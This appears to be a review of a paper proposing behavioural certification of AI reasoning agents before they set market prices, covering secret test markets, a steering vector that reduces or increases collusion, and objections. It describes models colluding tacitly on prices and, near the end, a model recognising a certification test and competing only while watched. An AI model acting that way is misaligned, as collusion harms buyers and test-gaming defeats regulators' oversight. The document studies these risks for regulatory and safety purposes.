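Since neither prompts nor reasoning reliably reveal collusion, *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* proposes that reasoning models should have to pass a behavioural test before they make market decisions. The paper, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, sets out four principles:

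- The test markets stay secret and change often, so that developers cannot train for them.
- Examiners judge prices and profits, not stated intentions. A model has to price near the Nash level, because low profits alone could come from absurdly high prices.
- The model faces many kinds of rival, including copies of itself and programs known to collude or compete.
- The certificate covers one fixed prompt template. Further training, extra instructions or changes to the model's internals make it void.

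The researchers' steered model gives some reason to think a model could pass certification. With the collusive direction subtracted, its average price was 1.49, compared with a Nash price of 1.47. The method also worked with three sellers, with prices on a different scale, and in most models of another family. But a firm could add the direction instead of subtracting it, which produced the most collusive seller in the study, so certification would need a way to prevent that.

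Simulated markets are simpler than real ones, and the features they leave out could make collusion easier or harder. The paper argues that real markets have stable competitors and predictable seasons, which make collusion easier. But random demand and the entry and exit of sellers weakened collusion in experiments by Calvano and colleagues.

Another objection is that software would face a stricter standard than people, who may lawfully follow each other's prices. The paper answers that the law tolerates tacit collusion among people only because they find it hard to sustain. This is less convincing for markets with two sellers, where people often colluded tacitly in older laboratory experiments. The paper also recommends that regulators assume reasoning models will collude by default. But models differ too much to safely assume this of any particular one. GPT-5.2, for example, reached cartel-like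 prices in only two of Tran and Yu's eight sessions.

Certification would be expensive to maintain. In experiments by Fish and colleagues, small changes to the wording of a prompt moved prices considerably, so it makes sense to void a certificate when the prompt changes. A firm that adjusts its prompt every week would then need weekly testing.

A model might also recognise the test and compete only while it lasts. The paper compares this to Volkswagen's diesel cars, which reduced their emissions when they detected a laboratory test. It suggests that examiners look inside the model for signs that it believes it is being tested, and suppress that belief during the examination. This requires access to the model's internals, which a shop cannot provide if it rents its model over the internet.
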